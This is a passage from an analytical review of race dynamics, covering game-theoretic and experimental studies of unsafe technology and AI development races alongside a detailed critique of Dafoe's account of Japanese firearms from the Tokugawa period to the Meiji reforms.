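Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results. As the estimates narrowed, the work became secret and received heavy funding. This fits their account, but a world war began in the same years, so enmity rose along with decisiveness and we can't separate their effects in this case.

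The "missile gap" fits their model less well. On their account, the Soviet Union might have prevented the American build-up by stating its strength honestly. But in their model a wide gap that both sides know about should calm the race, and the United States kept building after it knew it was ahead. It had over 1,000 missiles by 1965.

The paper also assumes that the states enter the race. Its conclusion suggests that a better model would let them stay out, since most states have never had a nuclear weapons programme.

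### Waiting for a safer version

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that move through three levels of knowledge about a technology at random times. In each period, a state can wait or deploy a version it knows how to build. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt its rival as well. At the highest level of knowledge, the technology is perfectly safe. Each state would rather lose the race than suffer the disaster, but the strength of that preference depends on the enmity between them.

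If enmity is low, or if early versions are too weak to be worth the risk, neither state deploys the technology until it is safe. Each state still wants to win, and nobody enforces an agreement between them, but each expects to do better by waiting. This is evidence against the idea that rivalry by itself compels adoption, at least among states that expect a safe version to arrive.

When enmity is high, the greatest danger often comes from a laggard that still has a decent chance of winning. It will probably lose if it waits, so it gambles on a version it doesn't fully understand. If it catches up, it becomes more cautious because it can get the same performance more safely. A laggard with hardly any chance gives up, so the risk falls again. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people in a simplified race behaved similarly, and those who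 fell behind chose the unsafe option more often.

Surprisingly, safety research can make a disaster more likely. In one example with low enmity, both states use their most powerful version whenever it has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster at each attempt. Above about 20%, both hold back while one of them is behind. Cutting the danger from 21% to 16% would therefore lead the states to use a version they had avoided as too dangerous. Further improvements would reduce the overall risk. With more enmity, states are readier to use the dangerous version, so safety research is less likely to increase the risk.

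All of these results describe the least dangerous of the stable outcomes, so two states that distrust each other could end up in a more dangerous one. Bargaining could also let them do better than these results suggest. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because each side loses something by breaking it.

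### Copying the careless

The players in all these models think ahead, whereas players in evolutionary models only copy whoever is doing well, much like the businesspeople in Alchian's account of markets. *To regulate or not* (2019), by The Anh Han and colleagues, describes a race that takes a fixed number of steps. Safe players take precautions, which lower their payoff, and move at normal speed. Unsafe players skip the precautions and move faster, but each risks a setback that affects only that player.

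As a simplified illustration, suppose the prize is so large that the cost of precautions hardly matters, and that it is worth more the sooner somebody wins it. Unsafe players move one and a half times as fast as safe ones. Two players of the same kind share the prize, while an unsafe player beats a safe one, who gets nothing. Players do better on average when everyone is unsafe than when everyone is safe, as long as the risk of a setback is below 33%. But in a population that is half safe and half unsafe, the unsafe players do better than the safe ones as long as the risk is below 78%.

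When the risk is between 33% and 78%, players who copy successful players will all end up skipping precautions and be worse off for it. A rule requiring precautions would help them in that range, but below 33% it would only slow them down. A large enough prize can outweigh a danger that falls on the adopter alone, just as the threat of conquest can.

This race depends on the prize being close. If the prize is many steps away, the costs and earnings along the way matter more, and being slightly faster matters less.

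### Whether holding back prevents the disaster

Two recent lines of work reach nearly opposite conclusions about how the risk of a disaster that would ruin everyone affects a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that the fear of coming second can make players race just as they would without the risk, however large the catastrophe would be.

Suppose a rival is certain to deploy a technology tomorrow, with a 30% chance of catastrophe. If a player deploys it today instead, the chance of catastrophe is still 30%. However large the danger is, it is the same either way, so the player's choice depends only on the prize. This is the reasoning behind "somebody else will do it anyway", and it is correct if somebody else really will.

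*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two rival firms that respond to each other. Each develops a technology until it decides to stop for good, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. At every moment, a firm weighs the profits it would gain from further progress against the chance of disaster. If another month of work would raise its future profits by 3% with a 2% risk of disaster, it continues even if its rival has stopped. If the risk is 4%, it would rather stop, provided its rival stops too.

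When each firm can immediately see what the other is doing, neither goes past the point where the risk outweighs the gain. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and then have no reason to continue alone. But if each firm learns what the other is doing only after a long delay, disaster may come before the rival reacts, so stopping first achieves little and both firms may race forever.

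The outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other. If each thinks the other is probably a fanatic who will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop immediately or race until disaster. Better monitoring doesn't always help here, because a firm that can quickly see its rival stop has more reason to wait for the rival to stop first.

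*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), a later paper by the same economists, lets firms pause and start again. It assumes that safety research advances at a fixed speed and that the danger begins only when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that research. "Pacing" means limiting capabilities so that safety can keep up.

Suppose two firms' profits would grow by 20% a year if both raced, and by 10% if both paced themselves to safety research. Together they would do better by pacing once the risk from racing was equivalent to losing more than about 10% a year. But a firm deciding alone also counts the business it could take from its rival, so only racing is stable at low risk, either racing or pacing is stable at middling risk, and only pacing is stable at high risk. A firm that can hide its progress for a while is harder to restrain, because it can build a bigger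 lead before its rival responds.

These models differ on whether holding back makes the disaster less likely. It doesn't if the rival will go ahead regardless, so even a player who fears the disaster may as well race. If the rival will stop when it sees others stop, restraint helps, and it becomes easier to sustain as the danger grows. Neither paper can establish which case applies to a particular pair of companies or countries. Fudenberg and Koh give some reason to doubt that competition always outweighs a shared danger, since the firms in their model care only about their own profits and still hold back when the risk is high enough. Firms that also cared about harm to the public would hold back more readily.

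### How much of the haste comes from rivalry

In *Racing to Ruin*, even a company without rivals would continue past the first sign of danger, because more advanced technology earns more. When there are rivals, the leading firm always goes at least as far as a monopolist would, so competition can be blamed only for what happens beyond the point where a monopolist would stop.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides AI companies' incentive to race into impatience for profits, indifference to the danger that a company imposes on others, and the contest for the prize itself. The distinction affects what a government should do. Merging two laboratories could end the contest between them, for example, but the merged laboratory might be just as impatient. The number of rivals does seem to matter, though. The same paper reports a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues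 (2026) that splitting an industry among more companies shifts its resources towards speed.

Historians and journalists usually see only the haste of a race, and Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, warns against inferring the payoffs from it. In her example, several cities each drag a wooden horse through their own gates, afraid that their enemies will get one in first. Their haste doesn't show whether a city gains by winning, which depends on whether the horse contains treasure or soldiers.

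## Laboratory games and simulation exercises

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoffs and so doesn't have to infer them from how much people hurry. Researchers have put people in situations like those in the race models to see whether they take the risks the models predict.

### Paying to prevent a shared catastrophe

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, studied whether a group would pay to prevent a disaster that would hurt all its members. A later study that repeated part of the experiment, *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, describes the rules. Six players received €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept the rest of their money, and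 the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

A player who contributed a fair share of the target, €20, would have €20 left. When the chance of catastrophe was 10%, players who gave nothing and let the group fail could expect to keep €36 on average, so failing made financial sense. At 50%, they could expect €20 either way. At 90%, they could expect only €4 if everyone gave nothing, yet only about half the groups reached the target. The higher risk gave players a good reason to cooperate, but each also had to believe that the others would pay.

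### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they needed to raise. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found that groups almost always avoided a catastrophe when they knew the threshold for it. Uncertainty about the severity of the catastrophe made little difference, but cooperation collapsed when the players didn't know where the threshold was.

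Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then tested how much uncertainty it takes. They put 500 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten, with ten groups for each version of the game. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students told one another how much they intended to contribute, but these pledges were not binding.

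In one version, the students knew the threshold was 150 chips. In the others, they knew only a range, and a computer picked the threshold at random from that range after they had bought their chips.

| Threshold (chips) | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
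| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 version still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding catastrophe. In the three versions with more uncertainty, catastrophe was certain for every group except one, which reduced the risk by 7%.

The incentives explain why such a small change in the range makes so much difference. Suppose the range is 140 to 160 and the other nine students buy 16 chips each. If the tenth student buys 15 instead of 16, she saves €0.95, the €1 price minus the €0.05 she would have got back. The missing chip makes catastrophe 5 percentage points more likely, which adds €0.75 (5% of €15) to her expected loss. So she does better to hold back, and so does everyone else. But when the range is 145 to 155, a missing chip adds 10 percentage points to the risk and €1.50 to her expected loss, so she does better to buy it. The incentive switches when the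 range is about 15.8 chips wide (15/0.95).

In the 140–160 version, each student would have taken home €32 if they had all bought 16 chips, and €16 if nobody had bought any. An incentive to defect of €0.20 per chip was enough to prevent full cooperation.

This calculation also shows why uncertainty about the damage matters less. If the catastrophe is equally likely to cost €10 or €20, falling one chip short of a known threshold still costs €15 on average.

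These results support the conclusion from the formal models that a shared danger can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. They also suggest that the change is fragile. This weakens the hope that fear of a dangerous technology will restrain its developers, because nobody can say in advance exactly how far research on a new germ, for example, can go before it causes a disaster.

But these experiments should not be generalised too far. The students chose only once, so nobody could respond to a member who held back, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models hold back because they expect their rivals to respond. The catastrophe was also mild, and Barrett and Dannenberg gave each student a separate €20 so that nobody could lose money overall. By their formula, a loss ten times as large would sustain cooperation over a range ten times as wide. On the other hand, nobody in the game could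 gain by getting ahead of the others, and a prize for doing so would probably have made restraint harder.

The students were also more generous than the theory predicts. In the three versions with the most uncertainty, the theory predicts that purely selfish players would buy nothing, but the students bought a fair number of chips, especially the cheap ones. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups that face an uncertain threshold cooperate more than groups that face no threshold.

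Talking can also help. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports better outcomes when players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected, although this didn't sway committed free riders. Barrett and Dannenberg's students could make pledges, but many broke them once it was in their interest. The researchers concluded that when the threshold is very uncertain, countries need a way to enforce their agreements, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

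### Striking first out of fear

Unlike collective-risk games, the experiment in *Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) let paired players attack each other, but gave them no incentive to do so. According to Hey Sigmund's *What Lies Beneath*, a popular account of the experiment, each player could press a red button that took 100 points from that player and 1,000 from the opponent, and disabled the opponent's button. If neither player pressed their button, both got 1,500 points, the highest possible score.

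A significant proportion of players attacked anyway. In *The Preemptive Strike Game*, her thesis on these experiments, Simunovic calls waiting clearly the better choice, but that depends on how much a player trusts the opponent. A player who presses first is sure of 1,400 points, while one who waits gets 1,500, or 500 if the opponent attacks. Pressing first therefore earns more on average if the chance of an attack is above 10%. Even an opponent who isn't hostile might attack out of fear.

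A follow-up with 176 participants, *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), tested whether players attacked out of fear or out of spite. Fear made them more aggressive, but spite did not. They attacked members of their own group as often as members of the other group. However, the researchers had formed the groups on a trivial basis, so this may not hold for nations with a long history of conflict.

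The experiments support the idea that distrust alone can lead to the worse outcome of a stag hunt. However, they are more relevant to surprise attacks than to adopting a technology, because a player who presses the button is safe from retaliation, while a state that builds a new weapon usually leaves its rivals able to respond. The comparison is closest for a technology that would let its first owner disarm everyone else.

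### A race for two pounds

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested a race model more directly. The researchers recruited people online and paired them as rival companies, and 340 finished the experiment. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved the company one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

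A winner who had always been unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the version. A winner who had been unsafe half the time faced half that risk. In a nine-round race, two players who were always unsafe could each expect about 61 points in the 10% version but 7 in the 90% version. Two players who were always safe would each get 59 in either version.

Nevertheless, people behaved much the same in all the versions. After the first round, they chose unsafe development 64% of the time in the 10% version and 56% of the time in the other two. Even this difference may not be due to the risk, because the researchers added the 10% version later and a much larger share of its players came from South Africa.

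The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would affect how safely they raced. The data supported neither prediction. This is a problem for models in which a large enough danger makes players stop racing. The result may be partly because one unsafe move in nine rounds was enough to beat a rival who was always safe, and that move carried only a 10% risk even in the most dangerous version.

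The rival's previous choice seemed to matter more. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were more than twice as high if the rival had done so in the previous round. The link was weaker in an analysis that allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, so some of it may just reflect who was paired with whom.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just been safe, the player who was behind chose unsafe development more often than the leader, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses. Among players who had just been unsafe themselves, the estimates suggest that leaders were slightly more reckless. These results only weakly support the prediction in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that laggards will gamble.

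The experiment can't show how much of the recklessness came from competition, because every player had a rival. Measuring that would require a version in which people developed the technology alone. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment provides little evidence about a danger that everyone shares.

### Role-playing the race to advanced AI

Role-playing exercises can include spying, treaties and elections, which laboratory games leave out, but their organisers have much less control over what happens. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of Intelligence Rising, an exercise that three of the paper's authors ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

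Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. They race to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each turn represents two years. The teams choose their policies and research without knowing what the others will do, and can keep their actions secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice, and another roll usually determines whether the final AI system is safe.

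Most games had between eight and twelve players. At least 39 of the 43 games included people working or training to work in AI development or governance. Five took place at effective altruism conferences, where many attendees already worried about AI. Players were mostly young, well-educated Europeans and North Americans.

Racing appears to have been much more common than cooperation in the games Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe, though they did not count how often each occurred. When research was public, the companies almost always raced one another. Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI together in only a few games, and usually at least one of them secretly broke the agreement. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the final system a chance to delay it for safety. No team accepted, even though the companies had spent much of the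 game telling governments how important safety was.

In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, much as frightened players pressed the red button. The facilitators thought the losing side attacked because it expected the winner to dominate it permanently. They came to believe that rival states needed an agreement guaranteeing each other's autonomy, whoever won. This fits the race models, in which players take fewer risks when losing is less terrible.

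Some teams held back earlier, and pausing before the most advanced systems arrived often prevented a catastrophe. In almost every game, at least one team argued for safety. The best outcomes came when teams built trust over several years and signed treaties with strong verification. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that AI has "no predetermined path".

These findings are hard to weigh because the facilitators designed the game, decided what happened in it, and later described it partly from memory, with written records for only 17 of the 43 games. One of their aims was to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. They also built some of the results into the rules. For example, the facilitator made a treaty easier to break if the teams had put little effort into verification, so the game isn't independent evidence that verification matters.

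The refusal to delay is the most striking result, because many of the players knew a lot about the dangers. But the games lasted less than five hours on average, and the decision came at the end, when the players had no future turns to protect and were probably curious to see how the dice would land. They were also playing roles, so when somebody who works on AI safety plays Alphabet and deploys a dangerous system, we learn what she thinks Alphabet would do, and she may be wrong.

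## Japan from the Tokugawa gun controls to the Meiji reforms

Dafoe looked for a society that had resisted the pressure of military and economic competition, and he told 80,000 Hours that Japan was an unusually clean case. He said the Japanese "uninvented" firearms in the seventeenth century and did without them for roughly two hundred years, until the arrival of American steamships left Japan no choice. The claim about the steamships is much better supported than the claim that Japan gave up firearms.

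### Guns in the civil wars

When guns arrived in 1543, Japan's central government had lost control of the country, and regional lords called daimyo had been fighting one another for decades. *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a short history from Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), gives the usual account. Portuguese traders sheltering from a storm showed their matchlock muskets to the lord of Tanegashima, a small southern island. He bought two and ordered a swordsmith to copy them. Some historians suspect that pirates and traders had already brought similar guns from Southeast Asia.

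By 1545, smiths in three places on the main island were making muskets. At first these were rare enough to serve as presents. In 1552 the shogun, by then Japan's military ruler in little more than name, gave one to a powerful lord whose loyalty he wanted. Within a few decades, lords were arming many common soldiers with them. Gunners made up about 30% of the Japanese army that invaded Korea in 1592, and in the campaign of 1600 one northern lord had 1,200 gunners in a force of about 2,700. No lord could safely go without guns while his neighbours had them, so this period fits the competition argument well.

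### The Tokugawa controls

Tokugawa Ieyasu won the decisive battle of the civil wars in 1600, became shogun in 1603 and destroyed his last serious rivals in 1615. His family governed until 1867. About 260 lords kept their lands and their own soldiers, and the Tokugawa government, known as the shogunate, worked hard to keep them weak. It made them spend every other year in the capital, Edo (now Tokyo), and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages.

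Gun control was part of the same policy. In 1607, the shogunate made Nagahama, on Lake Biwa, the only authorised centre of gunmaking. Smiths there could not share their methods with other provinces, and they had to report to Edo before they sold a gun. The shogunate later paid them a stipend whether or not they made guns, so that they would have no reason to supply anyone else.

The smiths who received this stipend kept supplying the shogunate's arsenals, and other smiths kept making guns elsewhere. Those in Sakai, near Osaka, made 3,883 guns in 1653, nearly forty years after the civil wars ended. Dafoe, by contrast, describes the stipend as a payment for *not* making guns and says it led the Japanese to forget how to make them.

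Sakai's gun output had fallen steeply by 1700, partly because gunsmiths needed official permission to sell. It would probably have fallen anyway, because peace had reduced demand for weapons of all kinds. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Inventing the Samurai*, production of arms and armour in general declined after the Shimabara rebellion of 1637–38, the last major fighting of the period.

The shogunate restricted foreign contact in the 1630s. It forbade Japanese people to travel abroad, expelled the Portuguese in 1639, and soon moved the Dutch to Dejima, an artificial island in Nagasaki harbour. It wanted to keep out Christianity and to stop the lords of western Japan from growing rich on foreign trade and arming themselves with the proceeds. Chinese and Korean merchants still traded with Japan, and the Dutch sent Edo regular reports on events abroad.

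### Whether Japan gave up the gun

In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, popularized the story that Japan had given up guns. He claimed that after 1637 the Japanese stopped using guns for over two hundred years and became almost entirely gun-free. Enomoto (2018) points out in *Giving Up the Gun?* that this must have fascinated readers who dreamed of a world without nuclear weapons. The story suggested that if one advanced country had given up a weapon, perhaps others could too.

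Some readers accepted Perrin's history but doubted its lesson. A reviewer in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine (*a giant step back*, 1979) enjoyed the story but didn't think that an unusual case from a closed feudal country during a long peace proved that people can control technology.

Japanese historians also rejected the history, because village records list many guns. Enomoto has collected some of the figures. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers owned more than 1,000 guns, while the domain's warriors owned only 200. The 955 households on Shiiba mountain had 436 guns in 1745, or nearly one for every two households, and 586 by 1836. After the Shimabara rebellion, the lord of the Karatsu domain confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels in his territory, but his successor returned them in 1639.

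Villagers wanted guns because boar and deer ate their crops. Howell (2009), in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, argues that for most of the period people regarded guns more as farm tools than as weapons. This changed only in the 1840s, when villagers began to fear gangs of masterless samurai and other drifters. By one estimate, the country had 150,000 to 200,000 guns, but Howell notes that this estimate is based on the size of the samurai population, so the true figure could be far higher.

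Warriors kept their guns as well. *Displaying authority* (Lauro, 2012) studies the place of guns in the parades and rituals of the Tokugawa rulers, and *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) describes how the meaning of a gun depended on who owned it. Schools of marksmanship had written more than two hundred scrolls on the subject by the end of the period.

The Japanese did stop improving their guns. A flintlock strikes a spark, so the soldier doesn't have to keep a cord burning as with a matchlock. The Japanese knew of flintlocks from 1643, and a Dutch captain gave one to the shogun in 1721, but flintlocks never came into general use.

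Lords and villagers in Tokugawa Japan did show restraint in using guns against each other. Enomoto describes an unwritten understanding that neither would shoot at the other. Protesting villagers fired guns to signal to one another, but very rarely at people. The shogunate helped maintain this understanding because it stood above both sides and punished private violence harshly. In 1610, it threatened to wipe out any village that used guns, bows or spears in a quarrel over land or water.

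The Tokugawa won a war with guns, kept them, and tried to stop potential challengers from having too many. Because they never refused the gun, the case is much less useful to both sides of the argument about determinism. Perrin needed a country that had refused a useful weapon while it still had rivals, and Dafoe needed a long refusal that competition eventually overcame.

### Perry's two visits

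Japan began copying Western weapons before Perry arrived. In 1825, the shogunate ordered coastal lords to fire on foreign ships on sight. Then Britain defeated China in the First Opium War, and in 1842 the shogunate withdrew the order and let foreign ships take on fuel and water. That year, the scholar Sakuma Shōzan reported that Edo's coastal defences were poor. In 1850, the Saga domain, which helped to guard Nagasaki, followed a Dutch book to build a furnace for casting iron cannon. But these efforts were patchy, and the shogunate was short of money and wary of letting the lords rearm.

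The Dutch warned the shogunate in 1852 that an American expedition was coming. Perry anchored off Uraga, near the mouth of Edo Bay, on 8 July 1853 with four ships. The *Susquehanna* and the *Mississippi* were paddle steamers, and they towed the *Plymouth* and the *Saratoga*, which had only sails. All four had wooden hulls, although Dafoe describes steamships made of heavy metal. This mistake barely affects his argument, because the Japanese were alarmed by the ships' heavy guns and their ability to move against the wind.

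Perry brought a letter from President Millard Fillmore, who asked for trade, coal and supplies, and decent treatment of shipwrecked American sailors. Fillmore suggested that if Japan was unsure about trade, it could suspend its ban for five or ten years as an experiment. In his own covering letter, Perry warned that he had brought only four of his smaller ships and would return in the spring with a much larger force if necessary.

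Dafoe also says that Perry gave the Japanese white flags to raise when they wanted his guns to stop firing. Historians dispute this story, which depends on a letter that survives only in Japanese copies and does not appear in the official American account of the expedition. Masato Miyachi, a historian of the period, argued in 2001 that the letter was plainly a forgery, while the critic Ken'ichi Matsumoto defended the story. Whether it is true matters little here, since nobody disputes that Perry threatened to come back with more ships.

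It is harder to say how much danger Japan was in. Perry was under orders to use force only in self-defence, and he had about a thousand men, too few to conquer a country of around thirty million. But Edo's roughly one million people depended on rice brought in by sea, and a few warships could have cut off the supply. Japanese officials, who did not know about Perry's orders, imagined what would happen if they refused his demands and acted on that, which is what Dafoe means by vicarious selection. They were right about the damage the ships could do but may have overestimated Perry's willingness to attack.

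The shogunate asked the lords for advice, which was unusual. Many wanted to turn the Americans away, but few thought Japan could win a war. Perry came back in February 1854, after seven months rather than the year Dafoe mentions. He brought seven ships at first, three of them steamers, and more followed.

The treaty the two sides signed on 31 March 1854 gave Perry less than Fillmore had asked for. It let American ships get supplies at two small ports, Shimoda and Hakodate, promised help to shipwrecked sailors, and allowed the United States to send a consul, but it did not open Japan to general trade.

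### From the treaties to civil war

Townsend Harris, the first American consul, obtained a trade treaty in July 1858. He told the Japanese that Britain and France, which had just forced new treaties on China, would demand worse terms if they came first. His treaty provided for more open ports, fixed the duties Japan could charge on imports, and let American consuls rather than Japanese courts try Americans accused of crimes. Britain, France, Russia and the Netherlands soon signed similar treaties.

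The Harris treaty took away Japan's control over its trade, but it also allowed the Japanese government to rearm by buying warships and weapons in the United States and hiring American military experts.

Many samurai wanted to expel the foreigners, and two of the strongest domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, fought them. In 1862, Satsuma men killed a British merchant who had got in the way of their lord's procession. Britain sent seven warships to Kagoshima, the domain's capital, in August 1863 to demand compensation. The ships burned much of the town in the fight that followed, but Satsuma's gunners killed thirteen British sailors, including the captain of the flagship.

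Chōshū began firing on foreign ships in the Shimonoseki strait in June 1863. The shogun could not punish those responsible, so the foreign powers did it themselves (Maher 2011). American and French ships retaliated that summer. In September 1864, seventeen British, French, Dutch and American ships destroyed Chōshū's batteries, and the four powers then demanded $3 million.

Both domains quickly stopped trying to drive foreigners out by force and started to buy their weapons. Satsuma made peace and developed close ties with Britain. In 1865, Chōshū bought about 7,300 guns through Thomas Glover, a Scottish merchant in Nagasaki, with Satsuma posing as the buyer.

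They were buying in the mid-nineteenth century, during what *Guns for the Samurai* (Romanchev, 2024) describes as one of the largest revolutions in military technology. A soldier with a smooth-barrelled musket could rarely hit a man more than a hundred metres away. The new rifles had grooves inside the barrel that made the bullet spin and fly straight for several times that distance, so an army with matchlocks stood little chance against them.

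In 1866, the shogunate attacked Chōshū with a larger army and lost. The last shogun resigned in November 1867, and in January 1868 Satsuma, Chōshū and their allies announced that the emperor would govern again. This was the Meiji Restoration. The new government fought the shogun's supporters until June 1869.

Dafoe says that "the sheer power of the steamship and cannon" forced Japan to change. Foreign ships started the crisis, but other Japanese with foreign rifles brought down the shogunate. The demands of foreign and domestic competition also conflicted. To defend the coast, the shogunate had to let the lords rearm, and it knew that an armed lord could turn on it. It took the risk and fell within fifteen years. This is an example of a group accepting a serious danger to itself because it considers refusal more dangerous.

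### The Meiji reforms

The new government began with hardly any troops of its own and relied on those of a few friendly domains. Yamagata Aritomo, a Chōshū officer, spent a year in Europe in 1869–70 and came back to help run the military. As the historian Richard J. Smith explains, French advice and assistance helped the government create an Imperial Guard in 1871. This force enabled the government to abolish the domains that same year and prepare for conscription.

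The conscription law of January 1873 made men liable for three years' service at the age of twenty, whatever their class. Farmers rioted against it, and samurai lost the profession that had justified their rank. Samurai who opposed the plan had already attacked one of its first supporters, Ōmura Masujirō, in 1869, and he died of his wounds. In 1877, tens of thousands of samurai rebelled in Satsuma, and an army made up largely of conscripts defeated them after eight months of fighting.

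Meanwhile, about half of the country's leaders had gone abroad. The Iwakura mission, named after the nobleman who led it, left in December 1871 with about a hundred people, many of them students. It visited the United States and eleven European countries and returned in September 1873. Its members hoped to prepare the way for better treaties. They made no progress on that, but they learned a great deal about factories, schools, armies and parliaments.

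Japan's first railway opened in October 1872 and ran 29 kilometres from Tokyo to Yokohama. British engineers designed it and investors in London lent the money. By 1889, trains ran from Tokyo to Kobe, some 600 kilometres away. State arsenals in Tokyo and Osaka made small arms and artillery, and in 1880 the army adopted a rifle that one of its own officers, Murata Tsuneyoshi, had designed. In the mid-1870s, the government employed more than 500 foreigners, but it let most of them go within about ten years as Japanese specialists took over.

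Japan defeated China in 1894–95 and took Taiwan. In 1904–05 it defeated Russia, a European great power, and destroyed most of a Russian fleet at Tsushima. Only about fifty years earlier, its soldiers had used matchlocks. It was still far from making everything it needed, since Britain had built all six of the modern battleships with which Japan entered the war with Russia.

### Choosing between teachers

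States that train another country's army usually attach conditions to their help, because they want the army to fight in their style and serve their interests. Neads (2021), in *Rival principals and shrewd agents*, uses nineteenth-century Japan to show how a weaker state can escape these conditions when several powers want to be its patron, by playing one off against another.

France and Britain competed for influence in Japan. French officers began to train the shogun's troops in 1867, while British diplomats were on good terms with Satsuma. After the Restoration, the new government took what it wanted from both. It brought in French instructors for its army in 1872 and a British naval mission in 1873, and it modelled its navy on Britain's.

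The second choice, to hire French advisers, was odd because Prussia and its allies had just beaten France. Waltz's theory suggests that Japan would have copied the winner and hired Prussians. Japan chose the French because it already had officers who knew French methods, and changing would have wasted their training. The army turned to Germany only later, hiring Major Jakob Meckel to teach at its staff college in 1885. This path dependence lasted for over a decade, even though Japan's leaders felt they had no time to lose.

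Neads argues that recipients who bargain in this way give up some military effectiveness in exchange for sovereignty. They mix foreign methods with one another and with their own traditions, and the mixture can work badly. Japan's forces were evidently still effective enough, since it won both of its wars. Neads's argument also adds to Dafoe's, because it implies that the rivalry between Western powers left Japan freer to choose how to respond, even though it made Japan's position more dangerous.

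### What competition forced and what it left open

By the 1860s, Japan could not have stayed closed. Satsuma and Chōshū tried to enforce the old policy, and foreign fleets bombarded both. No government could have kept the country independent for long without modern weapons, either. Dafoe is right that competition took away Japan's choice on these two points.

The Meiji government still had a choice about what kind of army to build. It could have used samurai, who already had some military training, and several of its members preferred that. Yamagata chose conscripts partly because he admired European armies and partly because he wanted soldiers who owed nothing to their old lords.

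The railway was even less of a military necessity. The war ministry thought the money should go to weapons. It also refused to give up land that the builders needed on the edge of Tokyo, so they had to carry that part of the line across the shallows of the bay on an embankment. Armies later found railways extremely useful, but the reformers who built Japan's first one had to overcome the soldiers' objections.

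Law and finance are harder to classify, because Japan both sought many of the Meiji reforms and was forced to adopt them. The treaty powers would not give up their own courts in Japan until it had legal codes they recognised. Japan wrote such codes, drawing first on French and then on German models, and the foreign courts closed in 1899. The historian Steven J. Ericson writes that the Western advisers at the Japanese finance ministry worked in a world where poorer countries were either seeking or being forced to adopt Western financial practices.

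Some changes owed more to a desire for respect. In 1883, the government opened a hall in Tokyo where ministers and their wives could dance with foreign diplomats, hoping this would help persuade the powers to revise the treaties. Dafoe prefers Japan to other cases because it seems relatively free of such imitation, but the later reforms included much of it.

With these corrections, Japan is good evidence for the weak version of the competition argument. Societies under different amounts of rivalry are usually too different to compare, but here the same country passed through three stages. Its lords adopted guns within a few decades while fighting one another, hardly improved them during two centuries of peace, and replaced them in less than twenty years when rivalry returned, first from abroad and then at home. Access to foreign ideas also changed between these stages, so rivalry may not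 be the only cause.

The conditional version also fits the Japanese case. In the 1860s, modern weapons gave a large advantage, foreign fleets were already using it, and Japan had no substitute for the weapons and no agreement that would protect it. In 1700, the advantage was small and no foreign power could exploit it. The theory predicts that Japan could choose whether to adopt such weapons in 1700 but not by the 1860s, which is what happened.

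Japan is a poor test of the strong version's claim that competition forces societies to adopt a technology *however dangerous it is*. Rifles and steamships threatened the Tokugawa family and the privileges of the samurai, but not the survival of everyone in Japan, let alone of people in other countries. A Japanese leader who feared modern weapons had no reason to think the world would be safer if Japan went without them.

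### How much the sea explains

Wiblin's suggestion that Japan could fall so far behind only because it was an island has some support. The Mongols, who had conquered much of Asia, tried to invade Japan in 1274 and 1281 and failed both times, partly because of storms.

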